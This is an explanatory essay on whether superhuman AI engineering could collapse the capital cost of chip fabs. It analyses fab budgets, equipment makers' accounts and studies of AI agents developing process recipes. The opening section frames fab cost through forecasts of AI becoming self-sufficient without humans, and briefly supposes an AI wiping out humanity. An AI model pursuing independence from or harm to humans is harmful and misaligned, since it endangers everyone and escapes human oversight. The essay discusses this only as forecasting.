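# Whether superhuman engineering could collapse the capital cost of chip fabs and factories

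## Fabs, capital cost and what "superhuman engineering" would mean

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. The most advanced fabs cost tens of billions of dollars each, and the owner has to spend that money before the first chip ships. These costs reflect what human engineers know how to do. An AI system that designed factories, machines and processes better than any human team might make the same output possible for far less money, or most of the cost might come from constraints that no designer can remove.

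The cost of a fab matters to forecasts about AI because it heavily affects how much an AI would have to build before it could survive without humans. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, to propose "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone. She means a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself if every human died, because it also had the chips, power plants and robots it depends on. An AI that wiped out humanity before reaching that point would not survive either.

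Forecasters usually estimate the cost of such projects by multiplying present prices. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein did this for TeraFab, Elon Musk's plan to make enough AI chips to draw a terawatt of power. They estimated it would need up to 358 modern fabs and $5 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims*. That is about $14 billion a fab. If a better engineer could build each fab for a tenth of that, the plan would cost $500 billion.

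Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also starts from present methods, but measures physical goods instead of budgets. Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow with robots in place of workers. In the model, physical output doubled roughly every year with 2017 production methods and no new technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which sets out the model in full, calls this a conservative lower bound for anyone who expects AI to also bring rapid technical improvement.

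In the full model, an economy that already has its steelworks and power stations gains little from cheaper chips. With plants staffed around the clock, it doubles in 0.88 years, and this falls only to 0.81 years if the robots and computers that replace workers cost nothing. Cheap fabs may help a builder much more if it has little money, no fab and no way to buy chips from anyone else.

### How a chip is made

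A fab makes chips by repeating a short cycle of operations many times on the same wafer. Li (2023) describes the main operations in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, written for ASML, the Dutch company that makes lithography machines.

A machine first deposits a thin film of a conductor, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, which changes chemically under light. Lithography then prints a pattern on the resist, using light to carry the pattern from a plate called a reticle and lenses or mirrors to shrink it. With the usual kind of resist, the areas exposed to light become soluble, and a developer washes them off. Etching removes the bare film with reactive gases or a chemical bath, while the remaining resist protects the rest. In some cycles a machine also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. The fab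 then strips off the leftover resist, cleans the wafer and starts again with the next film.

*Chip Manufacturing 101*, by the inspection-equipment maker KLA, adds steps that short accounts tend to leave out. Plating fills holes with metal to connect the circuits, and polishing flattens the surface. Inspection and measurement are repeated within the cycle because a defective wafer is not worth processing further.

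A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and they must line up to within nanometres (billionths of a metre). Only the layers with the finest features need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Older, less precise machines print the rest.

Counts of the steps vary a good deal. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (2026) gives 200 to 500 for older kinds of chip and 1,000 to 2,000 for advanced ones. But its data from an older kind of fab show about 1,300 steps for each batch of 25 wafers, so the count must depend heavily on what is treated as a step. Li writes of "thousands of steps" and of more than three months from design to production. A wafer's cycle time is the part of that period it spends passing through the fab.

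Each step also needs a recipe, meaning the machine settings that give the right result. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) note in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* that nearly half the steps use plasma, an electrically charged gas. A plasma recipe sets the pressure, power, flow of each gas and temperature of the wafer. An outsider who bought every machine in a fab but had no recipes could not make chips.

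### What a fab contains, and how it differs from other factories

Most of a fab supports the clean room, the one floor where chips are made. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical plant with four levels. Above the clean room, fans and filters keep the air clean and its temperature and humidity steady. The level below houses thousands of pumps, transformers and power cabinets, along with pipes that carry gases and liquids to the machines and take waste away. The bottom level holds the main pipes, electrical panels and chillers weighing up to 50 tonnes. Intel counts 1,200 production machines, each costing millions of dollars, and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. The structure takes 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and about 110,000 tons of steel.

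The air in a fab has to be extremely clean because a speck of dust is far larger than the features on a chip. According to ASML, most chipmakers' clean rooms have at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nm per cubic metre of air, and none larger. A clean, modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume.

In a car plant, a car body passes each station once, and a worker who finds a badly hung door can take it off and hang it again. In a fab, a wafer goes back to the same types of machine dozens of times, and a flaw in an early layer is often impossible to repair because it lies under every later layer. Fabs also take longer to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that most factories take one to two years to construct, and Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Intel allows three to five years and 6,000 construction workers for a fab.

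### Yield, capacity and node

Yield is the share of production that works. McKinsey's *Taking the next leap forward in semiconductor yield improvement* divides it into line yield, the share of wafers that aren't scrapped in the fab, and die yield, the share of those wafers' chips that pass an electrical test.

The yield of a whole production line is the product of the yields at every station, according to Glew Engineering's *Series on Semiconductor Processing and Integrated Circuits, Part 2*. If a process has 1,000 steps and each one keeps 99.9% of the wafers, only about 37% reach the end. To finish with 85%, the average step can spoil no more than about one wafer in 6,000. A machine that is much cheaper but slightly worse may therefore not save a fab money, and a process with fewer steps is attractive even if no single step gets cheaper.

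The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relayed a press report that TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, could soon reach 180,000 a month on one generation of technology across several fabs. Capacity also depends on the product, because a factory gets through fewer wafers a day when each chip needs more steps, according to Kiel University's *Getting Started*.

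Engineers call a generation of chipmaking technology a node and name it by a length, such as "3 nm" or "2 nm". The length is now only a label. According to Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, it stopped matching the features it once measured in the mid-1990s. On "5 nm" chips, neighbouring transistor gates are at least 48 nm apart and neighbouring wires 36 nm. The label can also mean different dimensions at different companies, as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* notes of "2 nm" chips from three manufacturers. So a low price for a "2 nm" fab proves little until one knows what the fab can make. Building for an older node is cheaper, but the builder gets a less capable product rather than a cheaper way to make the same one.

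### Which cost is supposed to fall

Capital cost is what a builder must spend on buildings and equipment before production can start. Running cost covers wages, electricity, chemicals, blank wafers and repairs after that. A designer can often trade one for the other, for example with a simpler machine that uses more power or wears out sooner. AI could therefore make chips cheaper without lowering the capital cost of a fab.

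Total cost also differs from cost per unit of capacity. Intel says a typical fab costs about $10 billion but does not give its wafer capacity, so readers cannot tell whether the fab is expensive for its capacity. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month has risen from roughly $16 billion at TSMC's 5 nm node to between $28 billion and $30 billion at its 2 nm node, or from $320,000 to almost $600,000 per monthly wafer start. The analysts pieced these estimates together from scattered data and are more confident in the upward trend than in the exact amounts.

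A fab's capital cost per unit of capacity can fall even if the price of the fab stays the same. If better scheduling let the same machines process 10% more wafers, capital cost per wafer start would drop by about 9%. Better yield doesn't change the number of wafer starts, but it spreads the same capital over more working chips. Raising yield from 45% to 90% would halve the capital cost per working chip.

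The gap between a machine's price and the resources that go into it is harder to pin down. A price covers metal, energy and hours of machining, but also wages, the supplier's profit and years of past research. Humanoid robots show how wide the gap can be. They contain much the same materials as a car, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts their present price in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. They cost that much because manufacturers build few of them and do a lot of custom engineering on each. The model assumes a price of $30,000 under mass production. An AI that owned its whole supply chain would pay no profit margin to suppliers, but it would still need the steel and electricity. Full automation would also disrupt prices themselves, so Binder measures growth in physical output.

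The resource floor is the cost of materials and energy, which would remain even if design, labour and profit cost nothing. The first-copy cost is the cost of developing and building the first working example of a new kind of factory. Later copies cost less, partly because the research is done and partly because producers learn from experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. A new type of fab could be very cheap to copy but extremely expensive to develop, and an AI with a small budget would have to pay for the development first.

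### Three grades of builder

"A much better engineer" can mean very different things, so it is worth fixing three grades.

A grade A builder does today's engineering work much faster and more cheaply. It draws up plans, writes the control software, follows up with suppliers and maintains the machines, perhaps through robots. Human engineers would recognise the fab it builds, which has the same kinds of machines and about the same number of steps as today's fabs. Binder's economy is a baseline for this grade because it automates labour and changes nothing else.

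A grade B builder designs better than the best human teams but must still experiment. It might find a process with half the steps, or a machine that does the same job with fewer precise parts, but it would have to test either one to be sure it worked. Kanarik and colleagues, who work for the equipment maker Lam Research, explain that models can't predict the results of plasma processing down to the atomic scale, because the wafer, gas and reactor parts interact in too many microscopic ways and there is too little data. Someone still has to process wafers and examine them, though a better designer may need fewer.

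At grade C, the far end of the scale, a builder approaches the limits of physics and might not build a fab at all. Cotra imagines that AI systems could eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Nobody has a working design for such machines.

Superhuman engineering, in the strict sense, begins at grade B. Grade A improves only speed and price, though the savings could still be large. The grades resemble the three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which run from human workers under AI direction, through robot factories, to nanotechnology. But Forethought's stages differ in what does the physical work, while these grades describe the quality of the design, so a grade B designer could still depend on human workers. One system might also be grade B at etching recipes but only grade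 A at the mirrors of an EUV machine, in which case the mirrors could determine the cost of the whole fab.

### How large a fall would count as a collapse

Twofold, tenfold and hundredfold reductions in capital cost are worth considering separately. The cost is measured per wafer start, for chips of the same quality at a similar yield.

By Creative Strategies' figures, halving the capital cost would make 2 nm capacity slightly cheaper than 5 nm capacity used to be. The industry would welcome that, but few people would call it a collapse. A tenfold reduction would cut the cost of capacity for 50,000 wafer starts a month to about $3 billion, at which point "collapse" starts to be a fair description. A hundredfold reduction would cut it to about $300 million, and estimates like Bernstein's would fall from trillions of dollars to tens of billions.

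The larger reductions in total cost are harder to reach because a big saving on one part of the bill leaves the others untouched. If a share *s* of the cost falls by a factor *k*, the new total is (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of the old one. Suppose an AI made four fifths of a fab a hundred times cheaper. The total would be 0.2 + 0.008, or about 21% of what it was, a less than fivefold reduction. To cut the total by a factor of 10, the savings have to reach more than 90% of the cost. For a factor of 100, they have to reach more than 99%, including basic materials such as concrete.

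People come to this question with sharply different expectations, as Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee show in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee thinks that work in the physical world nearly always takes longer and costs more than outsiders expect. Much of the knowledge that keeps a fab running has never been written down, and he suspects that if every employee in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects capable AI systems to pick up such knowledge through training or trial and error, and thinks they might leapfrog today's technology altogether. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

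## What the price of a fab pays for

To cut the capital cost of a fab tenfold, a builder has to save on items that make up more than 90% of the bill. Most of the money buys machines. In the one case where the maker's accounts are detailed enough to check, metal and glass seem to account for only a tiny part of a machine's price.

### How large the bill is

The analyst firm International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates that a 2 nm fab that can start about 50,000 wafers per month costs around $28 billion. A 3 nm fab of similar size costs about $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. That is about $560,000 per monthly wafer start for the 2 nm fab, compared with $400,000 for the 3 nm fab. The 2 nm figure agrees with Creative Strategies' range, but IBS made it before 2 nm production began, and Tom's Hardware thought IBS's related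 estimate of the cost per chip was too high.

Newer company budgets are at least of the right size. TSMC has committed $165 billion to its Arizona site, Quartz reports, for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. The fabs must average less than $27.5 billion each, because the total also covers the packaging plants and research centre. Such figures can be imprecise. Quartz gives the budget for Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, as at least $17 billion, while Brian Potter, in *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*, an article for the newsletter Construction Physics, puts the projected cost at $25 billion.

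Fab budgets can mislead even when they come with a wafer capacity, because they don't all cover the same spending. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) describes two announcements for 5 nm fabs. TSMC planned to spend about $17 billion in Taiwan for more than 80,000 wafers a month, and $12 billion in Arizona for 20,000. The Arizona budget was almost three times as large per monthly wafer start, but it covered all spending from 2021 to 2029, while the Taiwanese budget covered only the initial construction and equipment.

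TSMC later added a 3 nm phase in Arizona, which allowed a fairer comparison within one site. Patel and Ahmad calculated that spending per wafer start was 38% to 55% higher for the 3 nm phase than for the 5 nm phase. IBS's figure of a 40% increase from 3 nm to 2 nm is therefore plausible.

The consultancy BCG's larger estimate of $35 billion to $43 billion for a 2 nm class fab completed in 2026 is the cost of owning the fab for ten years, including running costs. For capital cost alone, $28 billion is a reasonable working figure, though it could easily be wrong by several billion.

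### Machines, building and services

Machines make up 70% to 80% of the cost of a modern fab, according to a Construction Physics analysis cited by Quartz. Patel and Ahmad put the share at about 80% of the initial investment. Semiconductor Digest reports a similar split from Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, which has worked on nearly 300 fabs. He puts the total at more than $20 billion, of which the building and its services take $4 billion to $6 billion. Samsung budgeted a somewhat lower share for machines at Taylor, $11 billion of $17 billion, or 65%.

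Quartz also gives a more detailed breakdown. Lithography machines account for about 20% of the total. Etching and deposition machines account for 40% to 50% of the spending on machines, according to the industry association SEMI. Close to two thirds of the building's cost goes on services such as ventilation, exhaust and ultrapure water. For a $28 billion fab with 80% of its cost in machines, the costs are roughly as follows.

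| Part of the fab | Share of total | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition machines | 32–40% | $9–11 billion |
| Lithography machines | 20% | $5.6 billion |
| Other machines (inspection, cleaning, polishing and so on) | 20–28% | $6–8 billion |
| Building services | 13% | $3.7 billion |
| Structure and the rest of the building | 7% | $1.9 billion |

Patel (2022), in *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?*, accuses ASML of consistently overstating lithography's share of spending on wafer-processing machines. ASML sells more than 95% of the world's lithography machines, so Patel estimates the share by comparing its revenue with that of the other large equipment makers. He gets about 22%, whereas ASML's own figures would imply nearly 30%. For a $28 billion fab, lithography machines would cost about $4.9 billion by Patel's estimate and $6.7 billion by ASML's figures.

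Patel's figure is an average over all kinds of fabs, and a 2 nm fab, which uses more EUV than most, could well be above it. But under either estimate, most of the cost would remain even if lithography machines were free: the fab would still cost 76% to 82% of what it does now. EUV machines get most of the attention in discussions of chipmaking because almost nobody can make them, rather than because of their share of the budget.

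The reasons fabs are getting more expensive are also unclear. IBS attributes the increase from 3 nm to 2 nm to the larger number of EUV machines. But Patel estimated that the number of process steps rose by 35% to 45% between 5 nm and 3 nm, close to the rise in spending per wafer start that Patel and Ahmad calculated for Arizona. Much of the extra spending may have gone on more machines. More steps also make the building more expensive because, as BCG explains, extra machines need a larger clean room and more equipment beneath it. A process with fewer steps could therefore reduce several of the costs in the table.

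### The same building at half the price

Blaschitz's comparison of countries is probably the best evidence that part of a fab's cost has nothing to do with physics. He says that building a fab costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while the machines cost about the same. American fabs also take longer to go from permits and design to the first wafers. They need 38 months and European fabs need 34, while his example of a very large fab in Taiwan took about 20.

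Dust and vibration are no easier to keep out in Taiwan. Blaschitz gives experience as one of the main reasons for the gap. Taiwan's suppliers are excellent, and its workers build fabs so regularly that their drawings can omit half the detail a Western drawing needs. BCG also finds that established chipmakers with experienced workers and partners build faster and more cheaply, though they lose some of this advantage in an unfamiliar region. Higher American wages presumably explain some of the difference too, since a large fab takes 30 million to 40 million hours of work, according to Semiconductor Digest. At an assumed $60 an hour, that labor would cost around $2 billion.

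This bears on Lee and Cotra's disagreement about unwritten knowledge. The missing half of the drawings is the sort of knowledge that Lee thinks outsiders underrate, and a builder without it pays double. But people do acquire it, and it consists of knowing how to do ordinary construction well, which a grade A builder might learn. Blaschitz's remedy for the West is to test the fab in a detailed computer simulation before building it, so that problems come up early. AI seems well suited to that work.

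However, constructing the building at Taiwanese cost would save only $2.8 billion, or 10% of the price of the whole fab, if the $28 billion is an American price that includes $5.6 billion for the building.

American and Taiwanese fabs buy their machines from the same few suppliers, so the equal prices they pay don't show that the machines' cost is physical, or what the machines would cost if they were made in a better way. Finding that out requires looking at the suppliers' accounts.

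### One machine, followed down its supply chain

ASML (2025) reports in its annual accounts that it sold 44 machines of its main EUV line, NXE, for €10.4 billion. The average price was €237 million each, including installation, up from €187 million a year earlier.

ASML does not publish a profit margin for each product, so a breakdown of that €237 million has to assume that an NXE machine is typical of what the company sells. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, its machines cost €11.4 billion to make in 2025 and sold for €24.5 billion. The company spent 14.4% of its total sales on research and 3.9% on selling and administration. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, was 52.8% for machines and services together. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, according to ASML's *Financial statements US GAAP Q1 2026* (2026).

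| Part of the price | Per NXE machine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the machine | €110 million | Average production cost of all machines, 46.5% of their price |
| Research and development | €34 million | Company-wide share of sales |
| Selling and administration | €9 million | Company-wide share of sales |
| Operating profit | €84 million | What remains |

So more than half the price pays for something other than producing the machine. The production cost also includes suppliers' profits. ASML's *Strategic report* says the company has 5,100 suppliers and buys about 80% of its bill of materials (the parts that go into its machines) from outside.

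Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, the only source of ASML's optics, is the largest supplier described in the accounts. ASML bought €4.4 billion of goods and services from Zeiss SMT and its parent in 2025, about 29% of ASML's cost of sales. The parent made a net profit of €1.3 billion on sales of €5.0 billion, a margin of 26%. If optics make up the same 29% of the cost of an NXE machine, they cost about €32 million, of which €8 million is Zeiss's profit. Both figures could be too low, because EUV mirrors may well account for a larger share of a machine's cost than the optics in simpler machines do.

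Together, the two companies' profits would come to about €92 million, or nearly two fifths of the price. Their contract partly determines how they divide it, because the price ASML pays Zeiss varies each year with both companies' financial results. ASML also owns 24.9% of Zeiss SMT's parent. ASML's accounts don't show what the thousands of smaller suppliers earn.

Labour is harder to separate out, because wages are part of production, research and administration. ASML spent €6.6 billion on pay and benefits for all its employees, about a fifth of its sales. A quarter of the staff work in manufacturing and supply chain management, and 37% work in research and development. If manufacturing staff cost as much as the average employee, and an NXE machine takes up their time in proportion to its price, their pay comes to about €16 million per machine. This excludes suppliers' wages, which are included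 in the price of parts.

Research differs from the other costs because ASML has to pay for it before the first sale, and the amount per machine depends on how many it sells. Its research spending rose from €2.0 billion in 2019 to €4.7 billion in 2025, a total of about €23 billion over seven years for its whole range of products. If an AI needed only 20 lithography machines and could develop its own design for a tenth of that sum, the research would still add €115 million to each one, slightly more than ASML's estimated cost of making an NXE. This is the first-copy problem again, and it is worst for a builder that wants only one fab.

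A builder that owned the machine makers could get every machine at production cost, with no charge for profit, research or administration. If every equipment maker's accounts looked like ASML's, the builder would pay 46.5% of today's price for the machines, and the whole fab would cost 57% of what it does now, which is less than a twofold reduction. This assumption probably overstates the saving, because ASML has almost no competition in its most advanced product, while several large companies make other kinds of machines. Any further saving has to come from the next layers of suppliers or from making the machines differently.

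### The price per kilogram

One way to judge how far the machine's price might fall is to compare it with the cost of its raw materials. The machine's price comes from ASML, but its weight and the material prices are rough assumptions.

Suppose an NXE machine weighs 180 tonnes. At €237 million, it costs about €1,300 per kilogram. A family car that weighs 1.5 tonnes and sells for €30,000 costs €20 per kilogram. Suppose also that 179 tonnes of the machine is ordinary metal, mostly steel and aluminium, at an average of €5 per kilogram, and that the last tonne is special glass at €1,000. The materials then cost:

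(179,000 × €5) + (1,000 × €1,000) ≈ €1.9 million

The machine's price is about 125 times the estimated cost of its materials. ASML also uses small amounts of more expensive materials, including gold and tantalum, but even if the true cost were twice the estimate, materials would be less than 2% of the price. Excluding ASML's profit, research and administration, the machine costs an estimated €110 million to produce, which is still nearly 60 times the materials estimate.

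Such a ratio does show that the machine's high price doesn't come from expensive materials. If the materials had cost €150 million, no designer could have cut the price tenfold without replacing them. The actual materials don't impose that limit, so in this sense there is a lot of room for savings.

But the ratio can't show that anyone could reach them. It combines everything above the cost of materials, including both profit, which an owner of the whole supply chain could avoid, and work the machine needs to function. A crushed NXE machine would contain the same metal and glass but couldn't print anything. Buyers are paying for parts with exactly the right shape and position, and the weight of the parts doesn't indicate how hard that is to achieve.

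Some of this work appears in ASML's accounts. Before shipping most of its machines, the company tests them in its own clean rooms under the conditions at the customer's site, then tests them again after installation. ASML also says Zeiss can make the optics only in limited numbers, using its facilities in two German towns. A better engineer might find a way to skip some of the testing or make the optics with simpler equipment. Whether that is possible depends on the physics of lithography and the methods available for shaping and measuring parts.

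Mass production could plausibly bring the price of humanoid robots closer to the cost of their materials. But a high ratio of price to materials cost can come from small volumes, a monopoly, or precision that nobody knows how to achieve cheaply, and each cause needs a different remedy.

The ratio can also rise when a machine becomes better value for money. Between 2024 and 2025 the average price of an NXE machine rose 27%, and the ratio presumably rose about as much. But according to ASML, the newest model processes 230 wafers an hour, 44% more than its predecessor's 160. The price and speed comparisons don't match exactly, since ASML's 2024 sales may already have included some of the newer machines. Still, a fab may well have paid less for each unit of lithography capacity while paying more per kilogram.

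### What a partial saving is worth

Different parts of the bill will probably fall by different amounts, if they fall at all. The formula for a single saving extends to this case. The new cost, as a fraction of the old, is the sum of each part's share *s* divided by its reduction factor *k*:

new cost ÷ old cost = *s*₁/*k*₁ + *s*₂/*k*₂ + … + *s*ₙ/*k*ₙ

A part that doesn't get cheaper has a *k* of 1.

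If AI made every machine in a fab ten times cheaper but did nothing for the building, the fab would cost 0.8/10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of its original price, since machines are 80% of the cost. The $28 billion fab would then cost $7.8 billion, about 3.6 times less. Even if the machines were free, the building would still cost 20% of the original price, so savings on machines alone can't cut the total more than fivefold.

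After such a saving on machines, the building makes up more than 70% of the remaining cost, so ordinary improvements in construction become more valuable. Taiwan's builders put up a fab building at half the cost of American ones. Matching them would have saved only 10% of the total before the machines got cheaper, but would now cut it from 28% to 18% of the original, a further saving of more than a third.

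The formula assumes that the fab's output stays the same and that savings on one part don't affect the cost of the others, though in practice they often will. If a machine costs half as much but works at half the speed, the fab needs twice as many, and a bigger clean room to hold them. A process with fewer steps lowers the cost of several parts at once. The reduction factors therefore have to describe each part's cost per wafer start, not the price of one machine.

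A single type of machine that doesn't get cheaper can limit the savings as much as the building can. If lithography is 20% of the bill and its price stays the same while everything else in the fab becomes ten times cheaper, the total cost again falls to 28% of the original. Here the dispute about lithography's share matters, because Patel's estimate would leave 26% of the original cost and the higher estimate 32%.

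## Finding manufacturing recipes with fewer experiments

Engineers still find the recipes for a fab's machines largely by trial and error. A better engineer could presumably find them with fewer trials. Researchers have tested AI systems on this task, which allows a rough estimate of how many trials they save and how much of a fab's price that affects.

### Why engineers test so few recipes

The number of possible plasma recipes grows exponentially with the number of settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows. Eleven settings with only ten values each give 100 billion recipes. Kanarik and colleagues think the real number may be many trillions, of which engineers typically try about a hundred.

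Engineers try so few recipes because each trial costs more than $1,000, which pays for the wafer, machine time and electron microscopy of the result. At that price, a program can't learn from millions of trials the way a chess program learns from millions of games against itself. The shortage of trial data also affects research on recipes. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) reports that its recipe generator hit its etching targets, but the data were random numbers drawn to resemble real recipes, so the result is weak evidence that the generator would work in a real chamber.

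### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik and colleagues used a game to measure the value of expertise. Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide by choosing a recipe of 11 settings on a simulated machine. After each attempt, the simulator returned six measurements and a cross-section image of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch of recipes submitted together, and the player who met all six targets for the least money won. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting them.

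Six engineers with PhDs played. They improved quickly at first, then slowed as they tried to meet all the targets at once. The three with more than seven years of experience spent about half as much as the three beginners for the same progress. The best of them finished after spending $105,000, which would buy 84 recipes at the engineers' average batch size of four.

The computer players used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. They had no built-in knowledge of plasma and began with 32 random recipes. Three algorithms made 100 attempts each, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers let one of the losing attempts continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000. The pricing put the algorithms at some disadvantage, since they submitted one recipe at a time for $2,000, while an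 engineer who submitted four together paid $1,250 for each. But that price difference is too small to explain a sevenfold difference in total cost.

The cheapest method was to let the expert start and an algorithm finish. Its median cost was $52,000 with the best algorithm and handover point. The expert also told the algorithms which range of settings to search, which alone raised a random recipe's chance of success from 0.003% to 0.27%.

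The timing of the handover mattered a great deal. At the earliest handover point, the algorithms beat the expert in only 20% to 43% of attempts, depending on the algorithm. If the expert kept going too long, the extra trials cost money without helping the algorithm. Early on, nearly all recipes are hopeless, and someone who understands plasma can rule most of them out without a trial. Close to the target, the settings interact in ways that even an expert can't predict, so choosing the next recipe requires measurements from that region. The algorithms changed many settings at once, whereas the engineers changed only one or two at a time in 95% of their choices, which probably held them back at this stage.

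### Language models as process engineers

Unlike the algorithms in the game, language models are trained on textbooks, so they might supply the expert's early knowledge as well as do the later search. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) tests part of this idea on the synthesis of new materials. When a language model chose the starting conditions from published research, Bayesian optimization did better than it did from evenly spread starting points, using the same number of samples. The paper also cites less encouraging work. In one study, language-model agents behaved much the same after researchers shuffled the results of their experiments, so they can't have been learning much from the data.

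*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers recipes for lithography. Light distorts small shapes as it prints them, so software alters the pattern on the reticle to compensate. The software's recipe may start as a few dozen lines of general settings, but engineers add a local rule whenever they find a spot that prints badly, and the rules can grow to tens of thousands of lines. A rule that fixes one spot can also spoil another.

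The VPEvolve agent had manuals, tools for examining the layout and a file of lessons that it revised after every trial. It worked on 20 small pieces of chip layout, ten from the layer that forms transistor gates and ten from the first layer of metal wiring. It could run commercial lithography software ten times on each piece. The table gives the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position, averaged over the ten pieces from each layer.

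| Method | Gate layer | Wiring layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimization | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| Best competing agent | 16.5 nm | 17.8 nm |
| VPEvolve without memory of its trials | 8.1 nm | 16.1 nm |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

Bayesian optimization could only adjust the general settings, not write the local rules that engineers rely on. On the gate layer, VPEvolve made most of its progress immediately, with a median error of 8.4 nm after one trial and 5.2 nm after ten. This resembles the human expert's fast start in the etching game. The wiring was harder, and its median error was still 18.5 nm after five trials.

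Li and colleagues simulated the printing in software and did not print any wafers. The layouts came from an academic design library for 45 nm chips, many generations behind 2 nm. They ran each case only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. All six of the other language models they tried improved on the starting recipes, with average errors of 7.7 to 10.3 nm on the gate layer and 16.7 to 17.4 nm on the wiring.

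### Growing films one layer at a time

Studies of atomic layer deposition say more about variation. This process grows a film by letting two gases into a chamber in turn. Each gas reacts with the surface until it runs out of places to react, so any sufficiently long dose gives the same thickness. Engineers look for the shortest doses that still nearly fill the surface. In the simplest case, the growth per cycle is

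*G* = *G*₀ × (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *ab*)

where *G*₀ is the growth with very long doses, and *a* and *b* are the shares of available sites that the first and second gas fail to reach. Both shares shrink exponentially with time. If a gas reacts at a rate of 1 per second, for example, a three-second dose misses 5% of the sites.

In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) had agents search for good doses on a simulated reactor that followed this law or a variant of it. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which are well behind today's best models. For each of five processes, each model made ten attempts from each of two starting guesses. Half the attempts ended within 2% of the maximum growth, and three quarters within 5%. The average number of trials per attempt was mostly between 10 and 15, about as many as human experts use.

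o3 needed more trials when its first guess was poor. When both gases reacted slowly, it needed an average of 26 trials if it started with doses of 0.2 seconds, but only 10 if it started with 2 seconds. Even after the extra trials, its recipes from the shorter start gave only 92% of the maximum growth on average. They also varied between attempts, with a first dose that averaged 3.2 seconds and had a standard deviation of 1 second. In a separate test without a starting guess, a one-sentence hint about the process cut the average from 21 trials to between 13 and 16.

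The agents had more trouble recognising a process that didn't fit the description they had been given. Yanguas-Gil added a side reaction that kept growing film for as long as the gas flowed. The agent noticed it in only three to six of ten attempts, depending on the reaction's strength. Its reasoning was mostly sound, but it often didn't try doses long enough to reveal the side reaction.

*LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent in a simulated reactor with invented chemicals, so that it couldn't rely on chemistry it had read about. In all three attempts, the agent worked out a pair of fast reactions. When one reaction was slow, it got stuck every time on a process with very little growth, and doubling the experimental time to two hours didn't help. The researchers then told the agent roughly how much a single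 layer of material should weigh, which an experienced chemist would have known from the start, and one of the next three attempts found the right process.

### What happened in real chambers

Tests on real equipment are rarer. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews work on agents that can operate an actual atomic layer deposition machine. The scores measure whether the agent issued the right command, not whether it grew a good film. Nine language models averaged 0.96 out of 1 when the request named the gases, and 0.82 when they had to work out the chemistry themselves. They did worse on processes that seldom appear in the literature, which is a bad sign for a builder that wants to invent new ones. However, the best model scored 0.96 even when it had to work out the chemistry.

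Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, went further and measured what the agent made. Their agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for all the scored runs, wrote recipes for a vacuum chamber that deposits thin films. The goal was a mirror with 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nm thick. The agent used deposition rates from the laboratory's records, and the pairs in its first two mirrors came out about 20% too thick. Carbon was building up 30% faster than the records implied.

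The researchers gave the agent these measurements, and it fitted a simple rule:

thickness = *r* × (*t* − *t*₀)

Here *r* is the deposition rate, *t* is the exposure time and *t*₀ is a delay of 6.07 seconds before material starts to build up. The new carbon rate was 0.05516 nm per second, so an exposure of 103.55 seconds should deposit 5.38 nm of carbon. The ruthenium would add 1.47 nm, for a total of 6.85 nm. The next mirror was 2.26% off, and a second correction reduced the error to 0.79%.

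This result covers only four mirrors in one chamber, and Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. But it suggests why a good theory saves so many trials. The agent started with the form of the rule, so it only had to measure a few constants instead of searching billions of recipes.

### Which trials a better engineer could skip

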